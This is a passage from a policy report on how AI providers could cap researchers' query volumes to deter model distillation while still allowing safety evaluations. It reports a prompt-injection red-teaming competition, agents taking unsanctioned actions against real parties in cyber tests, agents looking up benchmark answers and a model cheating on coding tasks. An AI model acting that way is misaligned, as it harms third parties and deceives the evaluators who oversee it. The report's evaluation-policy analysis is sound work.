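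Training a student on the collected text takes surprisingly little computing. A model with $N$ active parameters (those it uses for each token) needs about $6ND$ arithmetic operations to train on $D$ tokens. For a student with 37 billion active parameters, the same as R1, and the 400 billion tokens at the top of Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns, that is

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(400\times10^{9})\approx 9\times10^{22}$$

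operations. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about $4\times10^{24}$, so imitation would add only about 2%.

Reinforcement learning needs much more computing than imitation. Lambert notes that most of that computing goes to generating the student's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. Companies also have to experiment to learn which outputs help. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs. CNAS and Anthropic both argue that restricting chip exports would limit what Chinese companies can do with distilled outputs. If the calculation above is roughly right, such restrictions would hamper reinforcement learning and experiments far more than imitation.

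Lambert's experience suggests that good prompts may be scarcer than answers. That would help explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent live customer conversations to Claude instead of bulk queries. Customers' requests are real tasks that nobody has to invent. They also arrive at the pace people work, so even a fairly strict rate limit might not slow their collection.

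## How many model outputs does legitimate research need?

A thorough test of one model can take from a few hundred agent sessions to more than half a million short queries. The largest studies therefore need as many requests as broad copying seems to need. Their outputs are often much less useful to a copier, because many tests produce one-word answers, refusals or scores. But tests of hard reasoning produce worked solutions, the outputs a copier wants most.

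### Volumes in published studies

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), an early benchmark study by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), gives an idea of the upper end. It tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task, using 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens. The commercial APIs cost $38,001, and the open models used about 19,500 chip-hours. Each model received an average of 581,000 queries and handled an average of 406 million tokens. A provider sees only the queries to its own models, so this average matters more for a cap than the total.

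Agent studies run far fewer sessions, but each one is long. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran 21,730 sessions with nine models, on tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The sessions used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000. Smaller projects use far fewer tokens. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has 40 construction-finance tasks, and running each one five times took about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, or about 1,500 output tokens per session.

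How much research a grant can pay for depends heavily on the model. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), one run of 555 office tasks cost $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $191 with Claude Opus 5, although their scores differed by only two points.

Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, takes many attempts because most fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code, trying to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, or about 585 per participant, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants varied a lot around that average, since a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

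Testing the attacks on other models adds to the total. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) selected 4,700 attacks from an earlier competition and tested them on 19 models. Trying each attack once on every model would take 89,300 sessions.

Independent evaluators publish less about how many outputs they use. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model, and often has to restart when its software breaks or a task needs fixing.

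| Study | Models | Total | Average per model | Tokens per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 30 | 17.4 million queries | 581,000 queries | 406 million |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 9 | 21,730 sessions | 2,400 sessions | 278 million |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | 271,588 attempts | 20,900 attempts | – |
| METR | – | – | About 1,000 sessions | – |
| *CFAgentBench* | – | – | 200 sessions | 10.2 million |

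Social scientists sometimes ask a model to answer a survey as many different people. A study with 2,000 invented respondents, 50 questions and three wordings of each question would need 300,000 requests, more than the low estimate for broad copying. But if every answer is a single letter, the researchers receive only about 300,000 tokens, roughly the length of 30 long reasoned answers.

### Sample sizes for common and rare failures

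Much of this volume comes from ordinary statistics. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often a model breaks a rule, and the true rate $p$ is about 1%. To get within a margin $d$ of 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the researcher needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{3.84\times0.01\times0.99}{0.002^2}\approx 9{,}500$$

trials, of which about 95 would be failures. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. Measuring the difference between two models with the same precision takes about 19,000 trials of each.

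The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. If each task gets $m$ runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, $\rho$ would be about 0.67. Across a whole set of such tasks, 1,000 runs at six per task would give about as much information as 230 independent ones.

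Adding new tasks improves precision more than repeating old ones, but a wider variety of tasks also makes a better training set for distillation. Repeats still matter when a study tests reliability. *CFAgentBench*, for example, measures how often an agent gets the same job right five times out of five.

Rare failures take many more trials. If something happens once in 10,000 sessions, the number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

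$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)}\approx 30{,}000$$

Observing the failure once would take about 3.5 billion tokens and $55,000, at the average length and cost of the sessions that Kapoor and colleagues ran. One sighting proves that the failure can happen but gives little information about how often it does. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 960,000 sessions.

A small test can miss a failure that isn't very rare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. At that rate, someone who ran the challenge five times would have had a 65% chance of seeing no such action. The rate for a single model could be much higher or lower, since one model accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

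Skilled attackers can find failures with fewer attempts than random testing because they learn from each response, but they may still need a large query allowance. Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Deliberate attacks can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, so researchers may need both kinds of test.

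### Prompt variants and longer tasks

Small changes to a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Liang and colleagues found that details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. A researcher who wants a result that doesn't depend on one wording has to try several. With 200 tasks, five wordings, five repeats and 20 model calls per session, a study makes

$$200\times5\times5\times20=100{,}000$$

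requests to each model. In the first section's example, the model wrote 10,000 tokens in a session of 20 calls, so these 5,000 sessions would contain 50 million written tokens. The low estimate for broad copying had the same number of requests but about a billion tokens.

Sessions are also getting longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised success by roughly the same amount, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. The average run cost only about $10, and AISI attributes the total expense mainly to the number of tasks and repeats.

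A low token limit could make a dangerous model look safe. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI estimated that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, leading models could handle tasks that take humans about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. But on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, extra tokens didn't help, because every model's performance levelled off within the standard budget.

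Even a test that uses a very large number of tokens can leave a model's success rate uncertain. AISI built a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In its cyber-range experiment, AISI used up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts at that limit would take a billion tokens. Yet the 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7% to 65%.

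Researchers also need spare queries to rerun tests after mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues found a major bug in one of their agent programs only after running costly tests with it, and had to discard the results.

### Research that publishes conversations

Some research produces a collection of conversations for others to study. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents the million ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier, which contain over 2.5 million exchanges. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 100,000 of these conversations to study how AI systems fail their users.

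*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is a similar collection from a public website where people tried out and compared models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts nearly 1.5 million exchanges in the collection's English part alone, an average of about 60,000 for each of the 25 models involved.

Both collections are about as large as the million-example datasets used for broad copying, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) recommends WildChat for fine-tuning as well as safety research. The older answers would teach a current student model little. A new collection of long agent sessions with a leading model would be much more useful to someone copying the model, and to anyone studying how people use such agents.

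These projects don't fit easily under a cap on each researcher. WildChat's users sent their messages through the researchers' own applications, so a provider counting by account could attribute all 2.5 million exchanges to one small team. The traffic would look much like a reseller's. Free access can also attract unusual users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed a later version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. Cleaning it removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 internet addresses, or about 218 each. The remaining data had huge spikes in daily traffic, which the paper treated as mostly non-conversational activity.

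### What a copier could learn from the results

Suppose 9,500 harmful requests produce 9,405 refusals and 95 failures to refuse. At 100 tokens each, the refusals total less than a million tokens of repetitive text. A student model trained on them might learn to refuse, but that is of little use to someone trying to copy a model's abilities. The 95 failures may need protection for a different reason, since other people could learn from them how to get past the model's safeguards.

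Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on open models. They gave the full dataset to the British and American government institutes, and published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against an open Qwen model. The data would be a poor source of reasoning in any case, because they switched off reasoning for ten of the 13 models.

Researchers who collected full traces for a reasoning benchmark of 1,000 difficult mathematics problems would have a dataset as large as the one used to train *s1*, even if they only wanted to find out why the model fails.

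Safety studies differ in how much their outputs would teach a model trained on them. When AISI tests whether a model can attack a network, a successful session records expert work in cybersecurity, where providers already refuse many requests. One such session could be more useful to someone copying the model than thousands of refusals.

Scores are a poor substitute for agent logs. By inspecting logs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and that others had used the wrong credit card to book flights. The team published all its logs, an average of 2,400 sessions per model, so that others could investigate further. Some of the coding experiments described earlier improved a student with fewer than 1,000 sessions. But many of the published sessions failed or have nothing to do with coding, so they would make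 a less efficient training set.

### What access programmes grant

Researchers can usually buy as much access as their budget and the ordinary limits allow, but the amount of free access they receive varies widely. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 in API credits for research on responsible deployment, risks and social effects. At GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens, and excluding the cost of prompts, $1,000 buys 2,000 answers of 10,000 tokens. The 9,500 trials calculated above would cost $95 with 200-token answers and $4,750 with 10,000-token answers.

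The timing of research credits can be as much of a problem as the amount. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits, so an applicant who just misses a review could wait more than four months. Unused credits expire after a year. A researcher who runs out, or moves to another university, has to apply again.

Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme. In May 2025 the maximum was $20,000, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, the new maximum would buy 125,000 answers of 10,000 tokens, slightly more than the low estimate for broad copying. Anthropic decides how much each project gets, assesses applications for biosecurity risks and excludes residents of China, Russia and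 several other countries. It also gives free credits for safety and alignment research through a separate programme, which doesn't cover unreleased models.

The largest programmes for researchers provide chat subscriptions. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announces free access for 100,000 researchers, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the programme will start with 10,000. Anthropic is offering 10,000 free or discounted places. Chat subscriptions can help scientists write code or analyse data, but they are poorly suited to running thousands of controlled trials.

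Short-term credits make it hard to repeat a study when a new model appears. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the access programmes that 12 African evaluation projects had used. None of the programmes offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial ones had public rules on what researchers could publish. One project, which tested models in 17 African languages, relied on five separate short-term sources. Another made a smaller version of its benchmark so that others could afford to run it.

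A few established evaluators get more help. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. This solves the problem of cost, but leaves METR partly dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

### Researchers' complaints about limits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists "crushingly low rate limits" among the obstacles outside evaluators face. Evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks to test a model, and often have only days. If a provider updates the model partway through, the earlier results may no longer apply.

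A rate limit that barely slows someone copying a model through many accounts can stop an evaluator who has one account and a deadline. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 sessions of 50 million tokens each, or 50 billion tokens in total. This would take 35 days at a million tokens a minute, or 21 hours at the 40 million a minute that OpenAI allows its highest tier. It would take less time with a provider that doesn't count cached text towards the limit.

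Researchers who test chatbots as the public uses them face other restrictions. The API may leave out the consumer product's memory, safety filters and other features, so its answers may not match what users see. But *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, notes that terms of service, rate limits and bot detection all restrict automated testing through a browser. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that even a short study through a chat interface took extra engineering to keep data collection stable. It adds that large API studies cost too much for researchers with little funding, so well-funded groups partly determine which tests get done.

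## What cap could be set for each researcher?

A cap of about 50,000 requests and 25 million output tokens per project would let vetted researchers using an ordinary API run many of the studies in the previous section, while making broad copying difficult. Copying a narrow skill may take only 1,000 answers, so a cap low enough to prevent it would be too low for most researchers. A controlled research environment eases this conflict by letting researchers generate far more text than they take away.

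### Caps, copiers and ordinary studies

The number of researchers a copier needs is the number of outputs divided by the cap, rounded up. The table uses three dataset sizes from earlier sections: 1,000 worked solutions for contest mathematics, 17,000 for mathematics and programming together, and a million for a broad range of abilities.

| Cap per researcher | 1,000 outputs | 17,000 outputs | 1 million outputs |
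|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 34 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 4 | 200 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The next table shows which studies one researcher could finish under the same caps, assuming each model has its own cap and each agent session counts as one output.

| Study | Outputs per model | Cap of 500 | Cap of 5,000 | Cap of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench* | 200 sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
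| METR's task tests | About 1,000 sessions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 2,400 sessions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 points | 9,500 | No | No | Yes |
| Seeing a one-in-10,000 failure once | 30,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Survey with 2,000 invented respondents | 300,000 | No | No | No |
| Liang and colleagues | 581,000 | No | No | No |

Counting a session as one output understates a study's usage if the provider counts each model call. At 20 calls per session, the three agent studies need about 4,000, 20,000 and 48,000 calls. A cap of 5,000 would then rule out the two larger studies, and a cap of 50,000 would leave the largest only about 2,000 spare calls for mistakes.

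A cap of 500 would stop most of these studies and still fail to protect a narrow skill. One person could gather 500 solutions, as many as Ye and colleagues used to bring a student model to 51.5% on AIME, and two colleagues could gather 1,000. To stop one person from copying the skill, the provider would have to set the cap at perhaps 200 or 300, which would allow honest researchers little more than a pilot study.

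Caps are more useful against broad copying, provided that identities are costly. If bribing or inventing a vetted researcher costs $50,000, as assumed earlier, the recruits needed for a million outputs would cost $10 million under a cap of 5,000 and $1 million under a cap of 50,000. A larger conspiracy is also harder to hide. If each recruit had a 2% chance of exposing the scheme, it would have about a 2% chance of staying secret with 200 recruits and about a 67% chance with 20. If ordinary accounts were enough, at $30 each, even the cap of 500 would add only $60,000 to the copier's costs, so the provider would block research for very little protection.

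A cap of 50,000 requests isn't enough by itself, though. The low estimate for broad copying was 100,000 outputs, which two researchers could collect.

### Filtering, long answers and pooling

A provider should assume that a copier wastes very few queries, even though copiers usually discard some of what they collect. Under a cap of 5,000 queries each, Muennighoff and colleagues would have needed 12 researchers to send their 59,029 questions. But anyone who reuses their published list needs only 1,000 queries, which one researcher could send under the same cap.

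Hiding the model's reasoning gives a more dependable margin. A researcher with 50,000 requests would get about 100 full reasoning traces at the 0.2% extraction rate OpenAI measured for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the researcher would also get 50,000 answers and summaries, and a copier may be able to rebuild useful reasoning from those.

A cap on requests is much weaker if the model allows long responses, because a copier can put ten problems in one prompt and ask for ten full solutions. Under a cap of 5,000 requests, each researcher could then collect 50,000 solutions, and collecting a million would take 20 researchers instead of 200.

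A budget for output tokens closes this loophole. A project with 25 million tokens could collect 2,500 answers of 10,000 tokens, whether it asked for them one at a time or in batches. A copier would need 40 such projects to collect 100,000 answers and 400 to collect a million. Most honest studies would fit within this budget. A test that produces 9,500 refusals of 100 tokens uses about 1 million tokens. At 10,000 written tokens per session, as in the first section's example, METR's tests would use about 10 million and those of Kapoor and colleagues about 24 million. The budget should count only the text that researchers receive, since a copier can't train on hidden reasoning.

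A thousand agent sessions and a thousand worked solutions each come to about 10 million tokens, so a budget based on volume can't permit METR's tests and also prevent someone from copying the model's ability in contest mathematics.

The easiest way around a cap on each researcher is for colleagues to pool their allowances. Under a cap of 5,000, four people in one laboratory could collect the 17,000 examples between them. A shared allowance for each project would prevent this, but the provider would also need to limit how many full transcripts each project publishes.

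### Query volume in published proposals

Published proposals for outside access generally accept query limits but don't specify a number. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends letting evaluators see sensitive material, such as hidden reasoning, for a fixed period and "at a controlled query volume". It cites as a precedent the rate-limited access that Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, had to the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but doesn't give the rate. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives developers credit for outside access even if they limit queries, as long as they disclose the limits. A report by the NTIA, a US government agency, cites a proposal from the research group GovAI for a research API with several tiers of access based on trust.

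The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) is more demanding. Developers that sign it promise "adequate free access" for independent evaluators of models that could pose systemic risks. The evaluators should get the most capable version on the market, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safety measures. This commitment doesn't define "adequate" as a number of queries.

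Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the rate limits on public models may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. They sort access into three levels, from querying the model to seeing all of its internals. Deeper access includes log-probabilities, which reduce the number of queries evaluators need but also help copiers, so a provider might offer them only to vetted evaluators or only inside a controlled environment.

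The closest proposal to a cap for each researcher comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access. It rates the risk of model theft through queries as medium, meaning that queries help a thief but are not the main way to steal a model. That makes sense for theft in general, which includes copying the weights directly, but it may understate the risk of distillation, which works entirely through queries. The suggested controls include reviewing query patterns, limiting each evaluator's API to the task at hand and preventing exports, but not a cap. Google, one of the companies that would grant the access, helped to pay for the project.

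The number is missing because research hasn't yet established it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how different forms of access affect model theft and duplication. The distillation experiments described earlier answer part of this question by measuring how much a student model learns from a dataset, but none tested a cap on real researchers.

Social media companies set numerical request limits for researchers, but these limits are restrictive. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used test accounts on TikTok and Instagram, which saw 200 to 300 posts in about an hour of browsing a day. Under the companies' limits, researchers could track only a small number of such users each day, and in some cases only a handful a week. A language model provider that set a cap without looking at how researchers work could easily set it too low as well.

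### Generating outputs and exporting them

On an ordinary API, every answer the model generates goes straight to the researcher's computer. In a controlled research environment, the provider knows who each user is, every query goes into one log, and text leaves only after review. The main cap can then apply to the text researchers export rather than to everything the model generates.

*Structured access* (2022) describes an early version of the idea for research on a model's internals. A researcher uploads an analysis program, the developer runs it on the model, and the researcher receives only the results. The service described in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) also separates designing an experiment from running the model. It works with open models, and the paper encourages companies to adopt the method for closed ones.

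Suppose a team wants to know how often a model cheats on programming tasks. Inside the environment, it generates 100,000 outputs of 10,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all. A scoring program checks every output, and the researchers read as many as they need to make sure the scores are right. They find that the model cheated in 1,000 cases, or 1%. With 95% confidence, the margin of error is

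$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times0.99}{100{,}000}}\approx0.06\text{ percentage points}$$

The team takes out a table of statistics and 200 reviewed samples. If a cap had limited it to generating 200 outputs, the margin of error would have been about 1.4 percentage points, larger than the rate it wanted to measure.

The 200 samples contain 2 million tokens, or 0.2% of the model's output. A copier would need five such projects to collect 1,000 samples and 5,000 to collect a million. If the team had exported all of the output, this one project would have reached the low estimate for broad copying.

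A random sample of 200 would include only about two cases of cheating, too few to show readers what it looks like. If the researchers chose all 200, a dishonest team could pick the most instructive solutions, and an honest one might pick the most dramatic failures. One compromise is to let the team choose 100 and draw the other 100 at random. The *Code of Practice* sets a much lower minimum for developers' reports to the EU's AI Office, five random samples from each relevant evaluation, though the office can ask for more.

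Statistics can also contain useful training data. If the closed model had graded 100,000 answers from a student model, a file with every grade would be what a copier wanted for reinforcement learning. The environment should therefore release only averages over groups of answers. Reviewers would have to watch for overlapping groups, since anyone with the average for 100 answers and the average for 99 of them could calculate the remaining grade. Text hidden in the numbers is less of a problem, because a table of 1,000 six-digit figures can contain at most about 20,000 bits, enough for roughly 600 tokens of English.

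More text can leak through screens. If a remote user's screen shows 500 tokens at a time, 1,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each would fill 20,000 screens. A program that captured one screen a second could copy them all in under six hours. The environment should therefore limit the text it displays as well as the files it releases, or researchers should have to read the most sensitive material on site.

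Complete logs make copying easier to detect, because all of a project's queries are in one place, next to the researchers' stated plans.

But logs also let a provider watch its examiners. A draft EU regulation from March 2026 would let the European Commission make developers turn off logging that could track the Commission's tests. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports this because a developer that could see the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. OpenAI has given some outside testers access without retaining their data. An independent operator could keep the logs instead, which would resolve much of this conflict. The provider would learn how much each project had generated and see what was about to leave, but it would see individual queries only if the operator found signs of copying.

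Research on agents that browse the live web would remain difficult. Such an agent can send text out through any site it visits, so the environment would have to replace the web with simulated sites. Charnock and colleagues add that the technology for private access still needs to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. For example, secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

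### Ways to design a researcher's budget

Token budgets track the amount of training text better than request caps do, but they don't restrict some harmful uses enough. A million one-word grades would fit easily in a budget of 25 million tokens, which is why the proposed cap also counts requests. Researchers also struggle to predict how many tokens an agent will use. The provider could help by setting aside part of the budget for reruns and not counting its own failures against it. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) retried a question up to three times after an error, or up to five times for models with search tools. If failed requests counted, a bad connection could use up much of a study's allowance.

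Lower limits for dangerous subjects protect the outputs that could do the most harm. Javaheri and colleagues consider it a sensible trade-off to block cybersecurity questions for ordinary users, but those are often the questions that matter most to safety researchers. Suppose a provider allows 100 sessions of simulated hacking. If the model succeeds in 30, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, too wide to detect a modest improvement in the next model. If some dangerous action never occurs in 100 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. For these subjects, it makes more sense to limit how much output researchers can export from a controlled environment and allow plenty of sessions inside it.

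Project allowances require someone to decide what counts as one project. Dziemian and colleagues' red-teaming competition had 464 participants, who averaged about 45 attempts on each model. A cap of 500 per person would hardly have affected them, while an allowance of 5,000 for the whole project would have stopped the competition after about a quarter of its 20,900 attempts per model. A rigid allowance would also suit exploratory work poorly, because researchers don't know at the start how many queries they will need.

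If researchers can request increases, a provider can start with a lower cap without permanently blocking large studies. A team could begin with 5,000 requests, then show its early results and explain why it needs 500,000. The main weakness is the delay while the provider decides. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Waiting three days for a decision would have taken up about half of that time. For established evaluators, it would be better to grant the increase automatically and review the queries afterwards.

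Delayed release lets researchers publish their findings promptly but hold back full transcripts until they are less useful to a copier. The best open model was about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026, so after three to six months a copier might learn nearly as much from an open model. Until then, other researchers couldn't check the work unless they had access to the same environment. A long delay might also conflict with the *Code of Practice*, under which a developer normally can't hold up an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Researchers could avoid the conflict by agreeing to the delay in advance, but only for transcripts that aren't needed to understand the result.

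None of these designs is enough alone. The most workable combination for an ordinary API seems to be a project allowance that counts both requests and output tokens, and that the provider can raise quickly for large studies. The caps of 50,000 requests and 25 million tokens are a starting point based on the studies above. Providers should revise them as agent sessions grow longer and open models become able to learn from fewer examples.

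### Review work and power over critics

A sample of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words, which takes half an hour to read at 250 words a minute, so careful review of the 200 samples in the example would take 100 hours. Reviewing all 100,000 outputs would take one person almost 30 years. Software could search for passwords and dangerous instructions while reviewers read only excerpts, but they would miss some things. Researchers can reduce the reading by exporting only the passages that support a finding.

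Choosing who gets access takes time too, and the people who choose may favour familiar kinds of research. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that selecting researchers by priority area can leave out people with unexpected contributions. Social media companies have had similar problems. According to *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), Reddit's research programme accepts only people affiliated with institutions, which may exclude some public-interest researchers and civil society groups. A small allowance for anyone who passes a basic identity check would let some of the people left out do their research.

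The more serious problem is that a provider could use the cap against its critics. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access to leading models still depends on the developer's discretion. A company that disliked a researcher's last paper could delay approving the next request or cite security to withhold an embarrassing transcript. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reports that legal retaliation is a particular concern for researchers whose work threatens a developer's interests. A policy brief from Stanford HAI describes researchers who had to choose between waiting for access programmes that didn't respond and risking their accounts.

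The *Code of Practice* partly addresses this problem by having its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow its safety and disclosure rules. But it would be hard to prove that a company had refused a researcher a higher cap as punishment, since the company could always cite the risk of distillation.

An independent panel could make these decisions instead. *Structured access* suggests a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. Such a body could approve query budget increases and exports, give the provider a few days to object with reasons, and publish how often it refused requests. It would need its own funding, because a panel paid by providers might be reluctant to overrule them. It would also be an attractive target for thieves, since one break-in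 could expose outputs from several companies' best models.
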